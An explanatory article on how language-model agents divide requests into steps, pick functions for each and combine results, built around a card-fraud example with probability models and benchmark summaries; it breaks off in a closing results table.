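# How language-model agents break a request into steps, choose a function for each, and combine the results

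## What the task involves and the example used throughout

A language-model agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) running in a loop with access to other software. At each turn of the loop, the model reads what has happened so far and either requests a function call or gives its final answer. A function, which developers also call a tool, is a piece of software with a name and some inputs, such as a database query or an email sender. Many requests are too complex for any single function, so the agent has to divide them into steps, find a function for each step and combine the results.

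In Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents*, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang distinguish workflows, in which a programmer fixes the order of the calls in advance, from agents, in which the model decides the order as it works. They recommend agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps, but warn that agents cost more and that their errors can compound. A workflow also involves dividing the request and combining the results, but its programmer decides once, beforehand, how to do both.

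### A question about card fraud

Suppose an analyst at a payments company asks an agent, "Which card scheme had the highest fraud rate in 2023?" A card scheme is a network, such as Visa or Mastercard, that carries payments between banks. *DABstep* (Egg, Iglesias Goyanes and colleagues, 2025) includes a nearly identical question among more than 450 data-analysis tasks from the payments company Adyen. The agents tested had a file of about 138,000 anonymised payments and a manual explaining the company's terms. The figures below are invented and small enough to check by hand.

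| | Payments | Total value | Fraudulent payments | Fraudulent value | Rate by count | Rate by value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme A | 1,000 | €100,000 | 20 | €1,000 | 2% | 1% |
| Scheme B | 1,000 | €50,000 | 10 | €2,000 | 1% | 4% |

Scheme A is worse if the fraud rate means the share of payments that are fraudulent, but scheme B is worse if it means the share of money. Both readings are reasonable, and the question and payment records don't show which one is intended. The company's handbook defines the fraud rate as the value of fraudulent payments divided by the value of all payments, so the correct answer is B. The same ambiguity arises in real data. *Do LLMs Dream of Discrete Algorithms?* (Coelho, Li and Tee, 2025) describes the DABstep files in detail, and the fee rules in those files also measure fraud by volume in euros.

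One way to answer the question has six steps:

1. Read the handbook's definition of the fraud rate.
2. Keep only the payments from 2023.
3. Add up the value of all payments for each scheme (needs steps 1 and 2).
4. Add up the value of fraudulent payments for each scheme (needs steps 1 and 2).
5. Divide the fraudulent value by the total value for each scheme (needs steps 3 and 4).
6. Take the scheme with the highest rate (needs step 5).

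Decomposition means dividing a request in this way and recording which step needs which result. The steps can be drawn as a dependency graph, with one node per step and an arrow from each step to any step that needs its output. The graph contains no loops, because a step that depended on its own result could never start. No arrow connects the two sums, so the agent can run them in parallel. The arrows from the handbook to the sums are the easiest to overlook, because a computer can add up euros or count payments without a handbook. The sums still depend on the handbook because its definition determines whether the agent should add up euros or count payments.

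### One function call in full

A language model cannot run software by itself. In Anthropic's developer documentation, the model writes a request, the surrounding application runs the function and reports the result, and the model continues. To write a valid request, the model needs a schema, which is a machine-readable description of the function's name, purpose, inputs and their types. The schema below describes an invented function for the card data and follows the format in *Tools* (2026), part of the specification for the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard.

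```json
{
  "name": "sum_payments",
  "description": "Adds up, in euros, one scheme's payments in one year.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "scheme": { "type": "string" },
      "year": { "type": "integer" },
      "fraudulent_only": {
        "type": "boolean",
        "description": "If true, add up fraudulent payments only."
      }
    },
    "required": ["scheme", "year", "fraudulent_only"]
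  },
  "outputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "total_eur": { "type": "number" } },
    "required": ["total_eur"]
  }
}
```

To find the value of fraudulent payments on scheme A, the model writes a call containing the function's name and a value, called an argument, for each input.

```json
{
  "name": "sum_payments",
  "arguments": { "scheme": "A", "year": 2023, "fraudulent_only": true }
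}
```

The application runs the function on the payment records and returns the result:

```json
{
  "structuredContent": { "total_eur": 1000 },
  "isError": false
}
```

Real messages have a few more fields. In Anthropic's format, for example, every call has an identifier so that the application can match each result to its call, as *Handle tool calls* explains.

Steps and calls do not always match one to one. This function does both the filtering and the adding, but for only one scheme at a time, so the agent needs four calls to get the four totals. No call depends on another's output, so the agent could issue all four at once.

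Calls can also fail with an error. The Model Context Protocol specification distinguishes protocol errors, such as a request for a function that does not exist, from execution errors, such as a date outside the permitted range. The server returns an execution error as a result with `isError` set to true and a message explaining the problem. Applications should pass that message to the model, which can often correct its arguments and try again. A valid call that requests the wrong information produces neither kind of error. For example, if the model sets `fraudulent_only` to false by mistake, the function returns 100,000.

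An agent's catalogue is the full set of functions available to it, which may hold a handful or many thousands. Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard by which applications offer functions to language models. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to IBM's *What is Model Context Protocol (MCP)?*. An application that follows the standard supplies a list of its functions with their schemas and runs the calls it receives. MCP's maintainers compare it to a USB-C port because one kind of connection serves many devices. Developers download its main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the July 2026 release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The standard sets the format of descriptions and calls and lets the model choose the function, although the specification advises that a person should always be able to refuse a call.

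### Three difficulties

Coelho and colleagues name three difficulties for a language model that has to turn a user's question into actions: breaking the question into smaller, logically coherent steps, selecting or constructing a function for each step, and combining the steps into a solution that is both correct and interpretable. They argue that these difficulties arise because language models work by statistical association and lack the explicit structure that strict reasoning requires, and they propose having the model write its plans in the logic-programming language Prolog. They base this explanation on how language models work and give no accuracy figures. The division is useful even to someone who doubts the explanation, because an agent can fail at any one of these tasks while doing the other two well.

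Decomposition can fail even when the agent chooses a suitable function for each step and combines the results correctly. An agent that doesn't read the handbook may count the fraudulent payments for each scheme, divide by the number of payments and take the maximum. Its answer, A, is wrong because the plan left out the step of reading the handbook. Egg and colleagues found that agents in their tests often began calculating before they had read the documentation that defined the key terms.

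They also print a subtler case, a complete run in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, was asked to list the fees that applied to one merchant on one day. The model read the manual, found the merchant's details, examined the day's payments and returned 32 fees in the required format. Some of those fees did not apply. According to the manual, certain fees depended on the merchant's monthly fraud rate and other monthly statistics. The model never computed these, even though it had loaded the relevant passage near the start of the run.

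An agent can plan the right steps and still choose the wrong function for one of them. The DABstep payment records have one column for payments that the cardholder's bank disputed as fraudulent and another for payments that Adyen refused. An agent that needs the fraudulent total might pick a function that adds up refused payments. Its arithmetic would be correct, but the resulting percentage would be based on refused payments instead of fraudulent ones. When no suitable function exists, the agent has to write one, and a mistake in the new code can also make the result wrong.

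Composition fails when the agent combines correct intermediate results in the wrong way. Suppose the agent obtains all four totals correctly but divides each scheme's fraudulent value by the other scheme's total. This gives 1,000 / 50,000 for A and 2,000 / 100,000 for B. Both equal 2%, so the agent reports a tie. If it instead divides each scheme's total by its own fraudulent value, it gets 100 for A and 25 for B, and names A as the maximum.

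Coelho and colleagues also ask that the solution be interpretable, which a correct answer may not be. An analyst used to counting payments will take a bare "B" for a mistake, even though it is right. The answer "B, at 4% of payment value, the measure the handbook uses" lets the analyst check the reasoning.

### Scoring a run

Judging an agent requires a record of what it did. A trajectory is the complete record of one run: what the model wrote, what it called and what came back. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, write it as

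τ = ((a₀, f₀), (a₁, f₁), …, Finish(y)),

where each *a* is a call (a function with its arguments), each *f* is the feedback from that call, and *y* is the final answer. In their notation a call can also change the state of the world outside the model, for example by adding a row to a database.

End-state grading judges a run by whether the right data ended up in the right place, regardless of the steps the agent took. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent, which may write that it has booked the flight, but the grader checks whether the reservation exists in the database. For the card question, the grader only needs to compare the final answer with B.

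This kind of grading takes little effort and allows for unexpected routes, but it can mark a faulty method as correct. An agent that forgets to divide and compares only the fraudulent values, 1,000 and 2,000 euros, also answers B. DABstep limits such lucky answers by varying its questions. Its tasks come from 95 core questions, many of which Egg and colleagues reissued with different months, merchants or thresholds, so a method that works by accident on one version is likely to fail on another. Evaluators can also catch faulty methods by reading trajectories. The UK's AI Security Institute, which examined almost 6,400 trajectories from its own tests, uses them to supplement average pass rates with detail about how agents fail.

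Two scores are common in published results. Pass@1 is the share of tasks an agent solves in a single attempt. Pass^3 is the share it solves in each of three attempts, which matters more to a company whose customers expect the same service every time. If an agent has a 75% chance of solving each task, and the attempts are independent, its Pass@1 is 75% but its Pass^3 is 0.75³, or about 42%. An agent that always solves three quarters of the tasks and never solves the rest scores 75% on both. The gap between the two scores therefore indicates how inconsistent an agent is.

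### From semantic parsing to agents

Computer scientists worked on parts of this problem long before language models could attempt all of it. Semantic parsing translates a sentence into a formal expression that a computer can execute, often a query in the database language SQL. Two well-known test collections, WikiSQL (2017) and Spider (2018), pair questions with such queries. According to the comparison by Egg and colleagues, neither requires several steps of reasoning. A semantic parser could turn the card question into one query, but if it had only the payment records, it would have to guess whether to count payments or add up euros.

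Classical planning starts with a formal description of the available actions. In the Planning Domain Definition Language, which dates from 1998, a programmer specifies the conditions each action requires and the effects it has. A solver then searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal. *Understanding the planning of LLM agents* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) notes that converting an everyday request into this notation may take an expert, and that a few errors in the description can make the whole method fail.

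Language models removed much of the need for translation. In 2022, chain-of-thought prompting improved models' handling of complex problems by including examples of step-by-step reasoning in the prompt. ReAct, from the same year, alternated such reasoning with actions, and Decomposed Prompting passed the parts of a question to separate prompts. TALM, MRKL and Toolformer focused on individual function calls, teaching models to recognise when they needed a function and to format the call correctly. HuggingGPT (2023) combined these jobs. Its language model split a request into subtasks, noted the dependencies between them, chose a specialised AI model for each and wrote the final response. LLM+P, also from 2023, kept the classical solver. Its language model only translated the request into the planning language, and the solver found the plan.

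In 2024, MCP gave functions from different suppliers a common format, which made catalogues easier to enlarge. Xu and colleagues describe how research moved in these years from making one correct call to coordinating many, with dependencies between calls, parallel execution and recovery from failure. The DABstep results from early 2025 show how much harder tasks with many steps were for the models of the time. OpenAI's o4-mini, which had the best score on the hard tasks, solved 76.39% of the easy ones, most of which need a single source of data, and 14.55% of the hard ones, which require several sources and steps.

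## Deciding whether and how finely to divide a request

An agent could attempt the card question in one go, using the payment records and the handbook, or it could work through the six steps one at a time. Each step is easier than the whole question, but each also adds a chance of a mistake that could make the final answer wrong.

### The basic calculation

Suppose a single attempt at the whole request succeeds with probability p. If the agent instead divides the request into n steps, each step succeeds with probability q, however the others turn out. The divided request succeeds only if all n steps do, which has probability qⁿ. Dividing therefore pays only when

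qⁿ > p, that is, q > p^(1/n).

If a single attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.70 and the request is divided into n = 4 steps, each step's success probability q must exceed about 0.915 for dividing to help. Four steps at 0.95 all succeed with probability 0.81, which is better than the single attempt. Four steps at 0.90 all succeed with probability only 0.66, so dividing makes the result worse even though each step is far more reliable than the single attempt. Longer plans need much more reliable steps, since twenty steps at 0.95 all succeed only 36% of the time.

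The more often a single attempt succeeds, the more reliable each step has to be for dividing to help. If a single attempt succeeds 95% of the time (p = 0.95), each of four steps has to succeed more than 98.7% of the time. A stronger model usually does better on the steps too, so the formula alone doesn't show whether dividing becomes less useful as models improve.

The agent also has to divide the request correctly, which it does with probability d, and combine the results correctly, which it does with probability c, so the condition becomes d × c × qⁿ > p. Four steps at 0.95 with d and c both at 0.92 give 0.69, which is slightly worse than the single attempt at 0.70. *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2025) proves that dividing can therefore help only if d × c is greater than p and every piece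 is easier for the model than the original problem.

### Errors over a long run

The formula qⁿ treats the steps as independent, so its estimate can be too low or too high for real runs. It is too low when failures cluster. For example, if 5% of requests involve a corrupt file that ruins every step, and nothing else goes wrong, each step succeeds 95% of the time, but so does a run of twenty steps. The estimate is also too low when an agent notices and repairs its mistakes. But one mistake can also make the next more likely, and then a success rate measured on early steps overstates how well a long run will go.

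Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied long runs in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using a task that needs no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers. Each turn, they named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models they tested were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to fail that often.

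Accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns. When they made every earlier answer correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which they attribute to the length of the text. The more wrong answers they planted in the record, the further accuracy fell. Models with over 200 billion parameters largely overcame the effect of length but not that of the planted errors. The planted errors did not affect Qwen3 models that reason in writing before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

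The models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers alone and at adding pairs of numbers alone, but they had trouble keeping a running total while doing both. Asking them to recheck earlier work gave mixed results, because rechecking used up context and introduced new arithmetic errors. Taking a majority vote among several answers helped only a little. Removing older turns from the context helped more, but that works only if later steps don't need anything from those turns. In the card question, for example, later steps need the handbook's definition, so the turn containing it would have to stay.

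Reasoning before answering also increased how much a model could do in one turn. Sinha and colleagues looked for the longest list of words each model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, managed no more than six. These models date from 2025, and a developer using GPT-5 already had no need to split a hundred additions into separate calls.

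They also found no step size that suited every model. They held the total number of additions constant and varied how many the model did per turn. Qwen3-32B did worse with many turns of very few additions each, while Gemma3-12B did best at the two extremes and badly in between. A developer who changes models therefore has to test the step size again.

### Dividing until each piece is small enough

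Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies (RDD), the method of Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues, lets the model decide when to stop dividing a problem. The program prompts the model either to split the problem into a few smaller ones or to reply "This is a unit problem." It then repeats the prompt for each piece. The model or a function solves each unit problem directly.

Each piece has a label, and a later piece can use the label to refer to an earlier result. Once an agent has the totals for the card question, RDD could divide the rest like this:

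- P-1: A scheme's fraud rate is its fraudulent value divided by its total value. Scheme A had €1,000 of fraud in €100,000 of payments. What was its fraud rate?
- P-2: A scheme's fraud rate is its fraudulent value divided by its total value. Scheme B had €2,000 of fraud in €50,000 of payments. What was its fraud rate?
- P-3: Which is higher, {P-1} for scheme A or {P-2} for scheme B?

A scheduler solves P-1 and P-2, in parallel if the developer wishes, and puts their answers into P-3. The definition appears twice because the model solving a piece receives neither the original request nor the other pieces. If P-2 omitted the definition, the model solving it would have to guess the meaning.

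In the merge step, the model receives the original problem, the pieces and their answers, and combines the answers. The prompt also allows it to correct mistakes in those answers. In one run, the model had to replace each word in a list with its length and then reverse the list, but it left the list out of the pieces when it divided the problem. Because the merge step still included the original problem, the model detected the omission and solved the problem directly.

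The tests used Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, on two artificial tasks, listing the length of each word in a list and joining together the letters at a given position in each word. RDD was compared with ordinary step-by-step reasoning on the whole problem, repeated several times to use a similar amount of computation. With general examples in the prompt, RDD began to outperform the undivided method between 10 and 20 words on the letter task and between 5 and 7 words on the length task. With examples of the letter task itself, it began to do so between 20 and 50 words. On shorter lists, the undivided method did as well or better.

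RDD's accuracy also fell sharply with length. On 90-word lists with general examples, the model divided every problem correctly, solved 90% of the small pieces and merged correctly 81% of the time, but got only 11% of the final answers right. Each list took about 26 calls, and an error in one of them often carried through to the final answer. RDD was faster, finishing this test in under 6 hours, compared with 21 for the undivided method.

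### One step per call, with a vote

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took division as far as it can go. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. Their system, MAKER, uses separate model calls for each move:

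1. Give the model the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and ask for the next move and the resulting position.
2. Discard the response if it is too long or in the wrong format, since such responses are more often wrong.
3. Keep collecting responses until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.
4. Record that move and pass the new position to the next call.

In the worst case, all the wrong responses agree. If each response is right with probability q and an answer needs a lead of k votes to win, the vote then picks the right answer with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − q)/q)ᵏ). Raising this to the power of the number of moves, s, gives the chance of a perfect run. At q = 0.99, a run with a single call per move has practically no chance of completing a million moves without error. A lead of three votes raises the chance to 34%, and a lead of four raises it to 99%. The required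 lead grows only with the logarithm of s, so the total number of model calls grows in proportion to s × ln s.

Voting is this cheap only when the steps are small. If a single response covered 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy each, it would be entirely correct about once in 23,000 tries, so finding matching correct answers would take an enormous number of samples. According to Meyerson and colleagues, the cost grows exponentially with the number of steps per call.

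MAKER solved the 20-disc puzzle without an error. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason before answering, and accepted each move once it led by three votes. Nearly every move needed only a few votes, but one took 18 rounds. In some positions, the model repeated the same mistake more often than expected by chance, which the formula does not account for. Discarding badly formatted responses removed many of these repeated mistakes.

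This result gives little evidence about requests whose steps the agent has to discover. Meyerson and colleagues put the strategy in every prompt, so the model never had to work out what kind of step came next. Every step had the same form, and the position of the discs contained everything the next call needed. The researchers note that the experiment tests carrying out a plan, not finding one. Voting removes random mistakes, but it can't add a step that the plan leaves out. In the card question, an agent that never opens the handbook could take a thousand votes on the number of fraudulent payments, get the same correct count each time, and still answer A.

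Their proposed extension has the model suggest ways of dividing a problem and then vote on them. Early trials on multiplying large numbers were promising. *Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026) reports a similar limit with narrower tasks. Nine models, from one with 0.5 billion parameters to Claude Fable, scored the same at choosing an operation once the surrounding program had broken the task down. The one task that did not break down into smaller steps was writing the labels the whole method relies on, which is left to a person.

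### When dividing makes things worse

Much of the recent evidence is about dividing a request among separate agents. This adds a difficulty, because each new agent starts with only what the previous one passed on. A single agent can follow a plan with many steps and keep everything in one context, so the failure of a multi-agent system doesn't show that planning in steps was a mistake.

In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) weigh this drawback against the benefit of a shorter context. They tested gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, on ledgers of 20, 50 and 100 transactions. Some entries reversed an earlier transaction identified only by its ID, so the agent needed information from several steps back. One system used a single agent throughout, while the other started a new agent every five transactions and gave it a note of the balance and recent entries.

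| Transactions | Correct final balance, one agent | Correct final balance, fresh agent every five |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

Dividing the work gave better results than using a single agent at every length tested, although both systems did badly on long ledgers. The single agent's error rate per transaction rose from 2.7% when the context was under 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) to 71% when it was above 36,000. Anchan and Sen calculated that dividing becomes worthwhile at 10 transactions, but they tested no ledgers with fewer than 20.

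Their model also gives a rule for how many steps each agent should do. Let h be the loss from one handoff, and let g be the extra loss that each finished step adds to every later step by the same agent. Both are measured as the negative logarithm of the probability of success, so that losses can be added. An agent that does m steps loses about h/m per step to the handoff and gm/2 per step to the growing context. The total loss per step is lowest when m = √(2h/g). On the ledgers, h was 0.036 and g was about 0.0032, which gives 4.8 steps, close to the five they had chosen beforehand. The estimate of h is very uncertain, though, and its margin of error includes zero.

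Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, found the opposite on customer-service conversations with a simulated customer. They compared one agent with a team of three, in which one agent planned and talked to the customer, another used the database and a third advised on company policy. With output capped at a level based on the single agent's use, the team's success rate was on average 28 percentage points lower. Without the cap, the team at best matched the single agent's success rate, while using 5.5 times as many tokens. Some of the loss may come from this design and not from dividing the work, because the planning agent could not see the schemas of the functions its orders involved. Of its orders to change data, the database agent carried out only about a quarter exactly as written.

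Whether using several agents helps also depends on how the steps of the task relate to each other. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports effects on performance ranging from a gain of 80.8% on financial reasoning that splits into separate parts to a loss of 70.0% on planning where each step depends on the last. *MiroFlow* (2026) describes one way such a loss can happen. An agent misread a low-resolution image, and the next agent accepted the wrong conclusion because it lacked the details needed to check it. A single agent did better than several on that benchmark, GAIA, but several generally did better on the other two tested.

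The evidence on whether stronger models benefit from division is mixed. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* finds that extra agents add less once a single agent does well, and Yang and Shi put the turning point in that work at a success rate of about 45%. They add that the effect behind this figure was not statistically significant under a stricter test, and their own results were too variable to confirm or rule out such a decline. Other results show large gains for strong models. In a test cited by Anchan and Sen, the answers depended on transactions buried in long tables of prices. A division designed by an expert raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5, but raised the older GPT-4o's only from 22.1 to 22.6. Automatically designed teams gained at most 6.6 points. Dividing a short request may be unnecessary for a strong model, but a good division can still help when it saves the model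 from processing a long, distracting context.

### Signs of steps that are too large or too small

The most direct check is to run the same requests both ways and compare the success rates. Telling 81% from 70% with any confidence takes about 150 requests each way, since a gap that large can easily arise by chance with only 50. A developer who has fewer requests can still read the trajectories, which can suggest what to change.

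Steps are probably too large if, late in a run, the agent fails at something it does reliably in isolation or stops following instructions given at the start. In a separate test by Anchan and Sen, gpt-oss-20b left out the required answer line in a quarter of its responses when about 63,000 tokens of unrelated text came before the question, though the number it gave was nearly always right. Unusually long responses to one step are another warning sign. A step can also contain an unstated decision that should be its own step. For example, "Calculate each scheme's fraud rate" includes the choice between counting payments and adding up euros.

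Steps are probably too small if the pieces are right but the combined answer is wrong, or if an agent keeps asking for information that an earlier step already had. Another sign is that more of a run goes to notes and instructions between steps than to the work itself. Joining two neighbouring steps is a simple test, and if the success rate holds, separating them was not helping. Sypherd and Belle (2024) suggest in *Practical Considerations for Agentic LLM Systems* that starting with the smallest steps and combining them may be easier than dividing from the top. They cite evidence that putting several tasks in one prompt can improve performance on all of them. *LAGO* (2026) reports that four fewer tasks in a set of 50 were solved with decomposition turned off, and concludes that the value of decomposition depends on both the task and the model.

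## Producing the steps

Methods for dividing a request into steps differ mainly in what the agent knows when it chooses each step. An agent that plans every step in advance has seen only the request and the function schemas, while one that chooses a single step at a time has also seen the results of every earlier call.

### Writing the whole plan first

In plan-first methods, the model reads the request and the function descriptions and writes out all the steps, noting which earlier steps each one needs. A program checks the format, and the application then runs the steps, in parallel where the dependencies allow. *Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI* (Nathan, Guha and Kumar, 2026) uses plans of this kind to answer business questions about customer calls. Each step contains a function, an instruction for it and the numbers of the steps it depends on. A step may depend only on lower-numbered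 steps, which rules out loops, and it refers to their results with placeholders such as "(3)".

A model that has not read the company's handbook might write this plan for the card question:

```json
{
  "1": { "task": "Count each scheme's payments in 2023",
         "depends_on": [] },
  "2": { "task": "Count each scheme's fraudulent payments in 2023",
         "depends_on": [] },
  "3": { "task": "Divide (2) by (1) for each scheme",
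         "depends_on": [1, 2] },
  "4": { "task": "Take the scheme with the highest rate in (3)",
         "depends_on": [3] }
}
```

The checking program would accept this plan, because every step has the inputs it needs and the dependencies are right. The plan gives 2% for scheme A and 1% for scheme B, so the agent answers A. The plan doesn't look incomplete, because counting payments requires nothing from the handbook.

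Making "Read the handbook's definition of the fraud rate" the first step only partly solves the problem. The model writes the later steps before reading the definition, so it has no basis for deciding whether they should count payments or add up euros. It has to leave that open, for example by writing "Work out the two totals that the definition in (1) requires", and whatever carries out the step has to choose.

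The main advantage of a full plan is that a person can read and correct it before the agent sends an email or changes a record. The plan also shows which steps can run at the same time. Qiao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Agentic Workflow Generation*, timed each step of an older tool-using model and calculated how long the runs would take if independent steps ran in parallel. The calculated average was a fifth to a third shorter.

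### Choosing one step at a time

A ReAct agent writes a short piece of reasoning, makes a call, reads the result and repeats this until it can answer. On the card question, a good run could go as follows:

1. The agent lists the available files and finds the payment records and a handbook.
2. It looks up "fraud rate" in the handbook and learns that the company measures fraud by value.
3. It now knows which totals it needs, and calls `sum_payments` four times to get them.
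4. It divides, compares 1% with 4%, and answers B.

The agent chose the calls in step 3 after reading the definition, so it did not need to know about the definition at the start. But ReAct doesn't guarantee that the agent will open the handbook. If the agent opens the payment records first and sees a column marking fraudulent payments, it may start counting. It then gets 20 out of 1,000 and 10 out of 1,000, and neither result gives it a reason to look for a definition. Egg and colleagues observed that agents often calculate before reading the documentation, as in this example.

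ReAct suits requests in which one result determines what to do next, and it lets the agent respond to a failed call. However, it needs a model call for every decision, and each decision adds to the context the model must process later. It also produces no complete plan for a person to approve beforehand.

### Revising, delegating and comparing plans

An agent can also write a full plan, run the first step or two, and then rewrite the rest. In the card question, it could plan to read the handbook and then count payments. After finding the definition in the handbook, it could replace both counts with sums. This gives the agent an overview without fixing every detail in advance.

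In a simpler combination, the agent chooses each action with a fixed plan as guidance. Qiao and colleagues tried this in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. With a written plan, GPT-4's score rose from 27% to 41% on one part of the test and from 28% to 47% on another. The plans came from a small model whose training data included ALFWorld tasks, so some of the gain may come from what that model had learned about the environment.

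Models can also revise a plan before any step runs. Nathan and colleagues used one model call to label faults in each step, such as a wrong function or an instruction that covers too much, and another to edit the plan. The loop stopped when a full pass changed nothing, or after four passes. This loop can repair a missing dependency, but it calls no functions, so it can't look up what is in the handbook. The researchers also added examples of such revisions to the prompts of 14 models. Six then produced more plans close to the reference, five produced fewer, and three did not change.

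With delegation, a lead agent divides the request into subgoals, gives each to a separate worker with the information it needs, and combines the results. In *OrchBench*, Ren, He and colleagues (2026) isolated the middle step by giving models a finished dependency graph and having them assign the subtasks to workers and specify which results to pass on. A simulator then estimated the quality of the outcome. When each agent could hold only 16,000 tokens, several workers scored 0.725 and a single agent scored 0.423. At 128,000 tokens the scores were 0.859 and 0.852, so the advantage of delegation in this simulation came almost entirely from limited context. The simulated scores correlated at 0.816 with real results across six models, but the correlation ranged from 0.42 to 0.95 depending on which model was left out.

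The remaining method generates several candidate plans and compares them. Tree of Thoughts extends a few partial plans at a time and has the model discard the weaker ones. Reasoning via Planning uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many continuations and explores the promising ones more often. For the card question, one candidate might count payments and another might add up euros. This difference would show that the request is ambiguous, but a model that picks the plan that looks more natural could pick the wrong one.

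*DisasterBench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on 233 disaster-response tasks with 26 functions, many of them similar. A plan counted as correct only if every function, input and dependency matched the reference.

| Method | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Ministral-3B | Average of 14 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan, written directly | 68.2% | 54.1% | 10.3% | 44.9% |
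| Whole plan after written reasoning | 72.5% | 62.2% | 21.0% | 51.4% |
| Tree of Thoughts | 73.4% | 62.2% | 18.9% | 46.9% |
| Reasoning via Planning | 72.1% | 65.7% | 3.9% | 41.2% |
| ReAct | 70.0% | 64.4% | 36.9% | 54.3% |

ReAct had the best average because it helped the small models so much. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with Tree of Thoughts, but its lead over a single plan with written reasoning was two tasks out of 233, which hardly justifies the extra computation. More reasoning could also make results worse. DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 57.9% to 36.1% when it reasoned in writing before giving its plan, and Chen and colleagues report that long reasoning can interfere with the required output format. They compare the finished plan with a fixed reference, so their test doesn't measure how well a model adapts to an unexpected result, which is the main reason to use ReAct.

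These results are a reason to test the simplest methods first, especially with a strong model. Some agents choose the method themselves. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) compares the planning mode a model declares with what it then does.

### Decomposed Prompting

In many current agents, one model call produces the steps and separate components carry them out. In *Decomposed Prompting*, Khot, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) developed this modular design for models that learn from a few examples in the prompt. They took inspiration from an earlier system, Text Modular Networks, which needed a specially trained model to generate its questions.

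Their decomposer is a language model that writes what they call a prompting program. Each step of the program consists of a question and the name of the sub-task function that should answer it. A controller, which is ordinary software, sends the question to that function, adds the answer to the record and asks the decomposer for the next step. When the decomposer writes an end marker, the controller returns the last answer. A program for the card question could look like this, with invented functions:

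| Step | Sub-task function | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| #1 | `look_up` | How does the handbook define the fraud rate? | Fraudulent value divided by total value |
| #2 | `total`, for each scheme | What was the value of all payments in 2023? | A: €100,000; B: €50,000 |
| #3 | `total`, for each scheme | What was the value of fraudulent payments in 2023? | A: €1,000; B: €2,000 |
| #4 | `divide`, for each scheme | What is #3 divided by #2? | A: 1%; B: 4% |
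| #5 | `highest` | Which scheme has the highest rate in #4? | B |

A sub-task function can be a separate prompt with its own examples, a conventional program such as a search engine, or another decomposer. The developer can test each function alone, replace it without changing the others, and reuse it for other requests. For example, Khot and colleagues found that GPT-3 had trouble picking out the letter at a given position in a word, so they replaced that function with two easier ones. The first listed the letters with their positions, and the second selected an entry from the list. To reverse a long list, the decomposer called itself on each half until the pieces were short enough to reverse directly.

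On the letter task, the modular version outperformed ordinary step-by-step prompting, even when the step-by-step prompt spelled out the same sequence of operations. It did better because each of its separate prompts could include more varied examples of its own small task.

The decomposer still learned from human-written examples how to divide a request. If every example about payment data begins by looking up a definition, the model will probably do the same for the card question. If the examples go straight to the data, the modular form does not add the missing lookup.

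### Scoring a plan against a reference graph

An evaluator needs a correct plan to compare with a decomposition in order to score it separately from the final answer. In *TaskBench*, Shen, Song and colleagues (2023) created the plan before the request. They drew a graph of functions, with an arrow wherever one function's output could serve as another's input or one function could follow another in time. They then picked a small part of the graph and had GPT-4 write a request that would require exactly those functions and dependencies.

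A model under test receives the request and has to reconstruct the graph. Shen and colleagues score the functions and the arrows separately with F1, a measure that combines precision (the share of the model's items that are in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's items that the model found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The six-step plan for the card question has six nodes and seven arrows. Suppose one function does both the counting and the adding, depending on an argument, and a model gets everything right except that it omits the handbook step. Its plan then has five of the six nodes and five of the seven arrows, with no extra ones. Its F1 is 91% for nodes and 83% for arrows, but its answer is wrong. A plan can therefore score high on this kind of test even when it lacks a step the answer depends on.

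Qiao and colleagues built WorFBench, which scores each plan both as a sequence and as a graph. A program first pairs the model's steps with reference steps of similar meaning. The sequence score depends on how many paired steps appear in an order that the reference graph allows. The graph score depends on the size of the largest group of paired steps connected by the same arrows in both graphs.

If a plan for the card question contains an unnecessary arrow from one sum to the other, the agent calculates the sums one after the other and loses a little time. Leaving out the arrow from the handbook to a sum is more serious, because the application may start the sum before the agent knows what to add up. A model can make either mistake even when it lists all six steps in a good order.

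| Test | Model | Functions (TaskBench) or sequence (WorFBench) | Dependencies (TaskBench) or graph (WorFBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaskBench, AI models as tools | GPT-4 | 81.5 | 54.7 |
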